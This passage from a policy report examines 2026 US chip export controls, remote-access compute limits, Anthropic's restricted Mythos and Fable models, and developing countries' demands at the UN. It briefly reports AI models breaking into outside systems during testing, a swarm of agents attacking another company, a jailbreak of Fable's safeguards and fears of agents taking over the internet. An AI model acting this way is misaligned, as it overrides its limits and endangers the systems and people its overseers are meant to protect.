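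| D:4 | Missile technology | Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan, Yemen |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | Afghanistan, Cambodia, Central African Republic, Cuba, DRC, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe |

Membership changes over time. The United Arab Emirates was in D:4 in January 2025 but is not in Group D on the 2026 list. About 45 of Africa's 54 countries were in none of the three groups.

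The effect on a buyer depends on both its location and its nationality:

| Buyer | Diffusion Rule, as written | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan company in Kenya | Notice for small orders, national limit for larger ones | No licence |
| Indonesian company in Indonesia | Same as in Kenya | Licence |
| US cloud company in Indonesia | Could exceed the national limit with validated status | No licence, if the exporter files reports |
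| Pakistani company in Pakistan | Same as in Kenya | Licence |
| Congolese company in Kenya | Licence, usually refused | Licence, usually refused |

The other main part of the rule concerns renting. In 2009 BIS had issued an opinion that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. In H100s the threshold is

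12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The limit allows about 760 H100s but only about 330 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, which score around 36,000 each, so a fixed limit permits fewer chips as they improve. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A Chinese company could use that much computing to run a service or train a small model, but not to train a frontier model.

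Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because BIS counts data centres that share resources as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster. A centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after it has received its chips also needs a licence. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people.

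The restriction covers every D:5 country, although most commentary is about Chinese customers. It would also apply to a Congolese or Haitian company that wanted to rent 1,000 H100s, though hardly any could afford to.

BIS published the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Foreign governments and companies, like anyone else, can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may change the rule in response. In the meantime, they have to comply. BIS also warned that it might punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting their exports to the United States or lowering their status under the control system.

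### How governments and companies reacted

None of the Southeast Asian governments threatened to retaliate. Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, acknowledged short-term uncertainty for companies building data centres but pointed out that most AI services used by the public fall outside the rule. According to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026), her government planned to agree on a single national position, enforce its own rules against misuse, and ask Washington to clarify how licensing would work. She also urged operators to identify their customers and find out what those customers are computing, which is largely what BIS wants operators to do.

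Singapore's government said in a joint statement by two ministries that it was studying the details (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). It also defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that used their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said talks with American officials were under way (Stan, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, 2026).

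Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was the most openly critical of them, though he too conceded a good deal. He told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but would still let Chinese and other foreign companies invest and make chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have no other choice" if Malaysia is to advance its semiconductor industry. Anwar described the US condition as a ban on American companies exporting their Malaysian-made chips anywhere but the United States. The November rule instead restricts chips entering Malaysia and computing power sold from there to Chinese customers. He may have been describing a separate demand in the trade talks, but if he meant the November rule, he was refusing a condition it does not contain.

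Thailand's central bank forecast that the curbs would have a limited impact if certain conditions held, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) raised the concern that the exemption would give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators in the country.

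Nvidia then went further than required by the rule, which allows exports under licence. By November 26, its partners Dell and Supermicro had told customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that Nvidia was not letting their server orders ship. Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) was still reporting the halt on December 5, and nobody outside the company knew whether it was temporary. Indonesia's ministry had received no direct notice from the companies and was trying to assess a halt that no government had ordered. The reports of the freeze did not include Brazil.

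Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that only trusted partners would keep their access to American technology, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). He also said he looked forward to working with Singapore and Indonesia.

### Does diversion explain the choice of countries?

Washington's stated reason is that Chinese companies get around the controls through third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export control.

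The reason fits Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand fairly well. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore is investigating it. The Commerce Department has since blacklisted Megaspeed and other entities in the three countries. Reports also alleged that a former Megaspeed executive worked for Chinese intelligence, which China's government denies. Chinese customers are also important to the region's data centres. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of Southeast Asian capacity at 32% to 63%. This estimate is imprecise, but even the lower figure is substantial.

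Brazil's inclusion among the five is harder to explain, because it is far from the Southeast Asian routes and the blacklisting that followed the Megaspeed affair did not involve Brazilian companies. One possible reason is that TikTok, which was founded by the Chinese company ByteDance, has announced a very large data centre in the state of Ceará. But that concern would be about Chinese companies using chips inside Brazil, which the limit on remote access already addresses, rather than about chips leaving the country. The absence of the Emirates is also hard to explain, because researchers who study chip smuggling have often named them as a transit point.

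In January 2026, BIS began allowing case-by-case review for direct sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100. An Indonesian company that orders the same chip also gets case-by-case review, though the Chinese buyer has extra conditions to meet. It is odd to require a licence for Indonesia for fear that chips will reach China when Washington is prepared to license some of those chips to China directly. The strongest defence of the policy is that Washington can see and limit licensed sales, unlike smuggling and anonymous renting. The concern about diversion makes more sense for newer chips such as the B200, whose TPP is well above the 21,000 limit for China.

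The risk of diversion only partly explains the exemption for American companies. BIS has more power over a company with headquarters in Seattle than over one in Kuala Lumpur, so the security argument has some force. But a Malaysian company with careful controls and no Chinese customers still needs a licence, while an American competitor operating in Malaysia does not. BIS could have offered the same exemption to any company that passed an audit, as the Diffusion Rule did with its validated status. Concern about diversion probably explains why Washington acted in Southeast Asia, but the exemption also serves its stated aim of spreading American technology and benefits American cloud companies.

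### Controls compared with money, electricity and skills

Export controls do not seem to be the main reason developing countries have so little compute, since the countries without controls mostly do not have more of it. The US has never enforced a licence requirement against ordinary buyers in Kenya, Nigeria, Bangladesh or Peru, yet none of these countries has a large stock of AI chips. Malaysia also faced no enforced requirement until November 2026, and it attracted a boom in data centres, including a $15 billion Google project that Anwar cited. Saudi Arabia has needed licences since 2023 and is still building on a huge scale. Wealth, power supply and proximity to large customers predict where compute is located much better than licence requirements do.

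That distribution is extremely uneven. By the UN panel's figures, the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and Europe, Japan and the Gulf states have much of the rest. In 2025 Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at the University of Oxford surveyed the main cloud companies and found AI computing facilities in just over thirty countries, which left more than 150 with none. India and Brazil had some, but Africa had almost none outside South Africa. These surveys miss small private and university clusters, so more countries have AI chips than they show, but a few dozen chips in a university would not change the pattern.

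Money is the most widespread obstacle. A team in Lilongwe can rent chips abroad instead of buying them, and the new limit on renting does not apply to Malawian companies. At typical 2025 prices of two to three dollars per chip an hour, a single server with eight H100s costs between $11,000 and $18,000 a month. Average yearly income in Malawi is around $600. The price is prohibitive for a company that has to earn the money back from local customers, even when no export control applies.

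Electricity matters more for hosting a data centre than for using one. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the 50,000 chips in a middle-tier allocation would have drawn about 70 megawatts continuously. Malawi's power stations have a total capacity of somewhat over 500 megawatts, and many households have no electricity connection. Kenya's grid is several times larger but still too small for the biggest projects. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a geothermal data centre in Kenya that they hoped would eventually reach one gigawatt, when the country's peak demand was a little over two gigawatts.

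The shortage of skills is harder to measure. Large clusters need engineers who can earn far more in richer countries, and companies are unlikely to train such engineers where there are no clusters to run. But a survey by Zindi, an African network of data scientists, and the UN Development Programme found that only about 5% of the continent's AI practitioners had the computing power they needed. At least for research, many people seem to have the skills but lack the computing power to use them.

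The controls therefore matter most in a fairly small set of countries that could otherwise afford the chips. Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil are the clearest examples, and Vietnam and Pakistan may join them as their demand grows. The controls can also make funding scarcer in these countries. A Malaysian data centre operator may have financed its building expecting rent from a Chinese tenant. If the tenant leaves, local start-ups that hoped to use the spare capacity lose it too. The operator could look for an American tenant or buy Chinese chips, as some buyers are considering.

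The controls may also discourage investment in countries that they do not cover. The November rule allows the commerce secretary to add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, so the legal basis for covering Nigeria or Kenya already exists. Shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries went from needing no licence to being halted in less than two weeks, and a bank considering a ten-year loan for a data centre in Lagos has to consider that the same could happen in Nigeria.

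## Who decides which countries can use the most capable models?

A country with no AI chips can still use a frontier model over the internet if the company that runs the model and that company's government both allow it. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government each withheld models from most of the world for a time, citing safety or national security.

### How companies came to set the safety rules

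Companies started writing safety rules for their own frontier models before any law required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold at which a model would need extra protection. It tests each new model and, if one reaches the threshold, adds safeguards or holds the model back. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for weapons, so it released the model with tighter security and filters on dangerous questions.

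At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies like these. They agreed to set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. This gave the US government a role, and the Chinese government too, because one Chinese company signed. None of the sixteen was based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

A threshold includes a judgement about how large a loss has to be before it counts. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, counted three state laws on frontier safety policies in August. California's defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that cost Malawi $500 million would fall below the damage threshold, though it would equal about 4% of the country's yearly output. The same share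 of the American economy is more than a trillion dollars.

Companies also choose most of the outsiders who test their models. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, examine early versions of their models (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). Neither arrangement includes a developing-country government. Kenya helps develop testing methods through the international network of institutes, but membership does not entitle it to examine unreleased models.

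The US government's own review of new models is hard for outsiders to follow. On June 2, 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before trusted partners receive them. The administration kept the framework behind the order confidential, and in September a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) urged Trump to release it. If a model were late to reach Bangladesh, a ministry in Dhaka could not consult the criteria to find out why, and neither could most Americans. OpenAI has proposed making CAISI's evaluation compulsory, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that under this plan the agency could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

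### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic imposed a much stricter limit on Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had proved unusually good at finding software flaws, including serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before models this capable became common. The early partners included American technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, according to Business Today.

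On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the early partners had by then found over 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had prepared the expansion with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, and each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The expansion added more power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, as well as many vendors whose software other organisations run.

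Anthropic did not publish the list. The Financial Times, as cited by Business Today, named fourteen countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India was the only developing country among them. Anthropic said there were more than 15, so at least two were not named, and those could easily be the United States and the UK.

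Bloomberg reported that the Indian recipients would include Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, two large software companies, and CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team. Through CERT-In, the Indian government could use the model to scan the country's systems, but it would have no say over who else received it. Indian officials had also discussed access with US officials, which suggests that Anthropic did not control access alone. Rich governments had to negotiate too. The European Union got access in June after weeks of talks, according to Citizen Digital's *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order*.

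Anthropic said it had chosen organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours global vendors and populous countries. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so an attack on a power company that serves only Kenya would fall well short of that figure. But more than 150 million people use Pix, the instant-payment system run by Brazil's central bank. If Brazil really was missing from the June group, the number of people at risk cannot fully explain the selection.

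Most organisations in rich countries were left out as well. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools, but in June it had about 200 partners. It promised to expand further overseas, without naming the countries, and to offer a larger programme for verified defenders.

### What do outsiders lose?

In *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, published in Modern Diplomacy, Indonesian technology consultant Tuhu Nugraha argues that a few organisations get early warning and a chance to test the model, while everyone else has to prepare with less information and less time. Excluded countries also have no part in deciding what counts as harm or where to set the thresholds, even though their public institutions may be the first to suffer. Nugraha wants early warnings and limited testing partnerships for countries that will never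 build a frontier model.

Warning matters because when a vendor publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions, find the flaw, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the update. A large bank may install it within days, but a provincial hospital in Indonesia might take months. A programme that produces thousands of fixes therefore also helps attackers find thousands of flaws, which are most useful against organisations that update slowly.

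Releasing Mythos to everyone would have been worse than restricting it, because the model can find software flaws for attackers as readily as for defenders. Anthropic said in June that it did not have safeguards strong enough to prevent this misuse and knew of no other developer that did. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the restriction for much the same reason in his launch-day response, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

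Countries outside the programme also benefit from the repairs. Offices in Lagos run the same browsers and operating systems as offices in Chicago. Several Nigerian banks use Finacle, a banking system that Infosys makes, so an engineer who fixes a flaw in Bengaluru protects their customers. Sometimes giving a vendor access would help a country more than giving its government access. Dozens of developing countries keep their health statistics on DHIS2, an open-source system that a team at the University of Oslo maintains. Malawi's health ministry would probably gain more if the Oslo team had Mythos than if the ministry did, because the team can repair the code for everyone.

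However, shared fixes do not reach software that only one country uses, such as a tax system that a local contractor wrote for the revenue authority. Somebody has to scan that code locally. Supervised access for the emergency teams in Accra or Lima would add only a few users to a programme that, by press accounts, already includes NATO. Some governments might use the model to break into opponents' phones, and Anthropic would struggle to tell in advance which ones, but that is a reason to vet governments individually, as Anthropic presumably did with India's. The complaint about early warning and local systems is much stronger than the one that Anthropic kept Mythos from the public.

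Outsiders also had little time to prepare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

### The US order of June 12, 2026

Claude Fable 5 became publicly available in June. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but it had safeguards against misuse for hacking. On June 12, Anthropic received a US government export control directive requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

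The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the government's action the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

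*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that American commentators disagreed about the order. Dean Ball, who had worked briefly for the Trump administration, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar the British from using its best models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon.

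The US lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

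The order applied equally to Britain and Bangladesh, so it is not evidence that the US government singled out developing countries. But the government did let a small group of US cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 about a week before it lifted the controls. One company and one government department settled the remaining terms while customers in other countries waited.

### Reactions in India and Africa

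India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the shutdown revived an argument there about whether the country needs its own frontier models. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* described proposals for a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year and calls to use open-source and Chinese models. Some Indian start-ups were already trying to depend less on foreign suppliers. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, who chairs the Tata group, saw no need for such spending and argued that India should concentrate on applications, Outlook Business reported. A company that builds applications can switch models when one is withdrawn, provided another is good enough and its supplier will still serve India.

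African governments had less notice of the order than Anthropic did. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that they were reading about it in the news on Monday morning, three days after it was issued. The think tank saw the shutdown as part of a longstanding dependence on foreign companies for telecommunications, cloud services and digital identity systems.

ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, called access to such a service "a borrowed capability" that the lender can recall without notice. Its example was a health worker whose screening tool runs on a frontier model. Few clinics could have lost such a tool in June, because Fable 5 was at most ten days old. On June 2 Anthropic was still citing Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover, as an example of its latest public models. But the same order applied to a model that had been in use for two years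 could do the damage ICTworks describes.

European officials drew similar conclusions. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch", and a European Commission spokesman said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty. But Europe has more money than developing countries to act on this concern, and its AI Act gives it some leverage over American companies.

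The shutdown was also at odds with what the United States had offered its allies. At the New Delhi summit in February, the American delegation promised them "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies" while rejecting global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Four months later, customers of an American-hosted model learned that Washington could end their access in an evening.

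### The White House Accord

After a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems during testing, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. (His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.)

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It should also hire an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of them. None of the four layers includes a government, American or foreign.

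The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories left open turning its measures into law later.

They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. These standards may affect other countries more than the audits do. If six companies agree on how to test a model for dangerous behaviour, a hospital in Dhaka that uses one of their products will depend on that test. The Bangladeshi government could ban the product or regulate its use, but it would have little chance of changing the test.

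### Who would pace the frontier?

Some people in the industry want to go beyond audits and limit how fast frontier models improve. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They feared that AI would soon do nearly all the work of developing its successors.

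Amodei made a more detailed proposal in September. Progress had sped up, he argued, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test. A delay of even a year or two before models become critically powerful could give researchers time to make them safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps:

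- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments that each side can verify.

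Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow frontier development. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) objected that the industry should not police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. White (*AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*) found mixed reactions among policymakers around the world.

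Developing countries would have little formal say under this plan. India and Brazil are democracies, but they have no frontier developer to bring to the second step's talks. They could be among the "other democratic governments" in the third step, but in November Amodei (2026) summarised that step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as the United States coordinating with China while maintaining export controls. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also supports three chip-control bills in Congress in that follow-up essay.

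Slowing the development of frontier models could still help countries that have no say in the pace. Their banks and hospitals would have longer to prepare for the next model like Mythos, and a loss of control over AI would harm them as much as anyone. But these countries would also wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. The more lasting problem is for countries that hope to build advanced models later. If the limit applies to everyone, a Brazilian company starting in 2030 would have to obey a limit that others set after building their own lead. Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This will not reassure governments that share Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping.

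Jordan Ryan criticised an earlier version of Amodei's ideas on similar grounds. In a June essay, Amodei had proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous models, and that a coalition of democracies should coordinate regulation and share chips among trusted partners. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) observes that Amodei's essay mentions the developing world once, as a recipient of benefits. He argues that a closed coalition cannot inspect what happens outside its members' territory and will struggle to win cooperation from countries that had no part in writing the rules. He proposes a UN General Assembly process on how to verify limits on frontier AI, giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting testing standards, and having a body with broader legitimacy certify the most dangerous systems.

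Ryan admits that verification is difficult. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Time is another problem. In September, Amodei feared that a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The UN took longer than that just to convene its AI dialogue.

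IFP suggests a smaller role that could begin sooner. Besides joint guidelines between the United States and China, it recommends that countries with national AI institutes cooperate on managing the risks of automated research and on the technical means of verification. Kenya and India have such institutes, so they could take part without waiting for a new UN body. Countries that host data centres would have a different kind of influence, because an agreement to limit training would be hard to verify unless their governments let inspectors in. Malaysia and Brazil, for example, have no frontier developers, but a company could train a model in either country.

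## What do developing-country governments want, and do they agree?

Malaysia already hosts many foreign-owned data centres. Its foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the Global South could not "simply become a destination for data centres" while others made the decisions about AI, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Dunya News.

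The 128 are about two-thirds of the UN's members. The low starting point is unsurprising, since September 2022 was two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The statements that reporters and analysts picked out contain four main demands. Most governments made more than one, so the table groups them by the demand each stressed most.

| Demand | Governments that stressed it | Others that raised it |
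|---|---|---|
| A say in the rules | Barbados, South Africa, Malaysia, Türkiye, DRC (at the Security Council) | Pakistan, Belize |
| Access to technology and skills | Bangladesh, Cameroon, Laos, Nigeria, DRC (at the General Assembly) | Malaysia, Pakistan |
| Freedom to build national systems | India | Laos |
| Protection from harm | Belize, Pakistan | Malaysia, India |

Argentina is missing because its president, Javier Milei, wanted fewer rules and did not want to help write them. Barbados is high-income by the World Bank's measure, but it belongs to the G77 and often speaks up for small island states.

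### A say in the rules

Jahangir and Hendrix quote Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, who wanted AI governed by "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, who asked for Africa to have a stake in shaping the rules. These demands would need different institutions. A council of twenty states with three African members could give Africa a stake, but it would meet Mottley's condition only if every other state could comment on its rules before they took effect.

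President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye, a middle-income country outside the G77, called for a UN convention on AI. Unlike General Assembly resolutions, a convention would bind the states that ratified it. But states can refuse to ratify, and the day after Erdoğan spoke, the United States told the Security Council that it opposed global governance of AI. The United States has the most frontier developers, so a convention without it would give members little say over frontier AI.

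The DRC adjusted its demands to the forum. Its foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive other people's standards. In the General Assembly, its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, focused on the digital divide. She supported the UN dialogue and a proposed fund for building capacity, and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt.

### Access to technology and skills

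Prime Minister Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh said he did not want the digital divide to become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. He was right to ask for affordability, because money has been a bigger obstacle for Bangladesh than export controls. Cameroon linked access to reform of the international financial system, which also makes sense if money is the main obstacle.

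Technology transfer is a harder request. Companies own the frontier models and the chip designs, so a government that promised to transfer them would have to buy them or compel the owners to share. Skills are easier to provide. Saudi Arabia, for example, told the Assembly it was setting up an international network of training centres.

A country can receive all of this without gaining any say in the rules. The American delegation at the New Delhi summit offered its allies advanced AI while rejecting global governance. A government that wanted only what Bangladesh asked for could reasonably accept that offer, but Mottley could not accept it without giving up her main point.

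### Freedom to build and protection from harm

In a speech, India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation" to develop its own models and decide how to deploy them in line with national priorities (Business Standard's *Nations should shape own AI ecosystems, says EAM Jaishankar at UNGA* (2026)). He promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South. Earlier in the week he had chaired a meeting of Global South countries, where he said that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026)).

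Jaishankar blamed others besides the West. He complained that "non-market practices and market denial" were undermining the Global South's right to industrialise, and diplomats usually use "non-market practices" to refer to China's subsidies.

India's demand that each nation be free to build and deploy models as it sees fit is hard to combine with Mottley's demand for common rules, because the rules would bind only the countries that choose to follow them. An agreement to limit training would bring out this conflict soon, since India is one of the few developing countries that might want to train a model near the limit. Malawi could support both principles without giving anything up.

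The governments that wanted protection worried about different harms. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, warned that badly governed AI could expose critical systems, displace workers and leave developing countries dependent on rules designed elsewhere. He added that national laws could not control a technology that crosses every border. Hasan worried about the water, energy and land that data centres use in countries that receive little of the profit.

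African governments had already agreed on a longer list of risks in the African Union's AI strategy, which the Union's Executive Council endorsed in July 2024. Okolo and Raji explain that the strategy covers four groups of risk: environmental damage, problems within AI systems such as bias, structural effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. A Bletchley-style agreement on frontier risk would address only a small part of that list. The strategy is better evidence of common priorities than any single speech, because dozens of experts from across the continent contributed to it and ministers then had to approve it.

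### Disagreements over pace and regulation

Speaking for President Bola Tinubu, Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, gave the most optimistic of these speeches. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he told the Assembly. He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and blamed much of the anxiety about AI on distrust between people. His passage on AI ran to two paragraphs and ended by inviting the world to work with young Nigerians (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026).

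His complaint about exclusion came earlier in the speech and concerned the Security Council rather than AI governance. He demanded at least two permanent African seats on the Council, with a veto for as long as vetoes exist. The Council had begun discussing frontier AI the day before, so such a seat would have given Africa a say in that too.

The speech does not fully represent what Nigeria wants. A year earlier, Shettima had insisted that AI must stand for "Africa Included", according to a United Nations summary (2025). In the same week as the speech, Kashifu Inuwa, the head of Nigeria's IT agency, urged world leaders to be more inclusive so that new technologies would not deepen inequality (Vanguard's *UNGA 81* (2026)). In December 2024, Nigeria's House of Representatives gave a second reading to four combined AI bills. One of them provides for risk assessments and penalties, so Nigerian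 legislators, at least, do not regard all concern about risk as paranoia.

Milei went further, arguing that government control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". Argentina would offer tax incentives, limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, and promise not to regulate in advance. His objection applies as much to a rule made by 193 states as to one made by seven, so a larger role for Argentina would add another government opposed to regulation. On this question Milei is much closer to the US government than to those of Turkey or Barbados.

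Pakistan took the most detailed position on frontier AI. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must control the design of AI systems and limit "the speed and nature of their future capabilities", as Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) put it. He took the calls to slow down seriously, but worried that a few countries would set the pace while restrictions held the others back, which could turn a safety agenda into a strategy of technological exclusion. He wanted the decisions to be made in UN forums open to every state.

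Pakistan had a direct stake in this as well as a general worry about fairness. It is in Country Group D:4, so its buyers need a US licence for advanced chips. Two months after Dar's speech, Amodei proposed that the United States coordinate with China on the pace of AI development while keeping its export controls, which is close to the combination Dar had warned about. Pakistan could support a limit on the leading developers, but it would have trouble defending one that came with tighter controls on its own chip purchases.

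Dar's proposed forum of 193 states would include Argentina, which opposes regulation in advance, and India, which wants each country to decide for itself. Neither would readily agree to a common limit on the pace of AI development. Pakistan's demand for universal participation could therefore prevent the pacing that Pakistan says it takes seriously, unless the forum could act without consensus.

Europeans made some of the firmest requests for common safety rules that week. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, called for shared safety requirements for the most capable models. Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and possibly an international institution. By Norway's count, 22 leaders supported it at the launch. Developing countries differ too much on such rules for anyone to assume that including them would make an agreement stricter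 or weaker.

### The South Centre and civil society

Two statements to the first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, explain what developing countries want in more detail than a few lines in a General Assembly speech. One came from the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of more than fifty developing countries. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes AI as primarily a development issue for the Global South and states that discussions of AI governance will be legitimate only if the Global South has an equal voice in them.

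The South Centre made seven demands, which cover most of what governments later asked for in New York:

- control by developing countries over the national data used to train AI, which it wants treated as a sovereign resource
- finance for infrastructure, including a global fund
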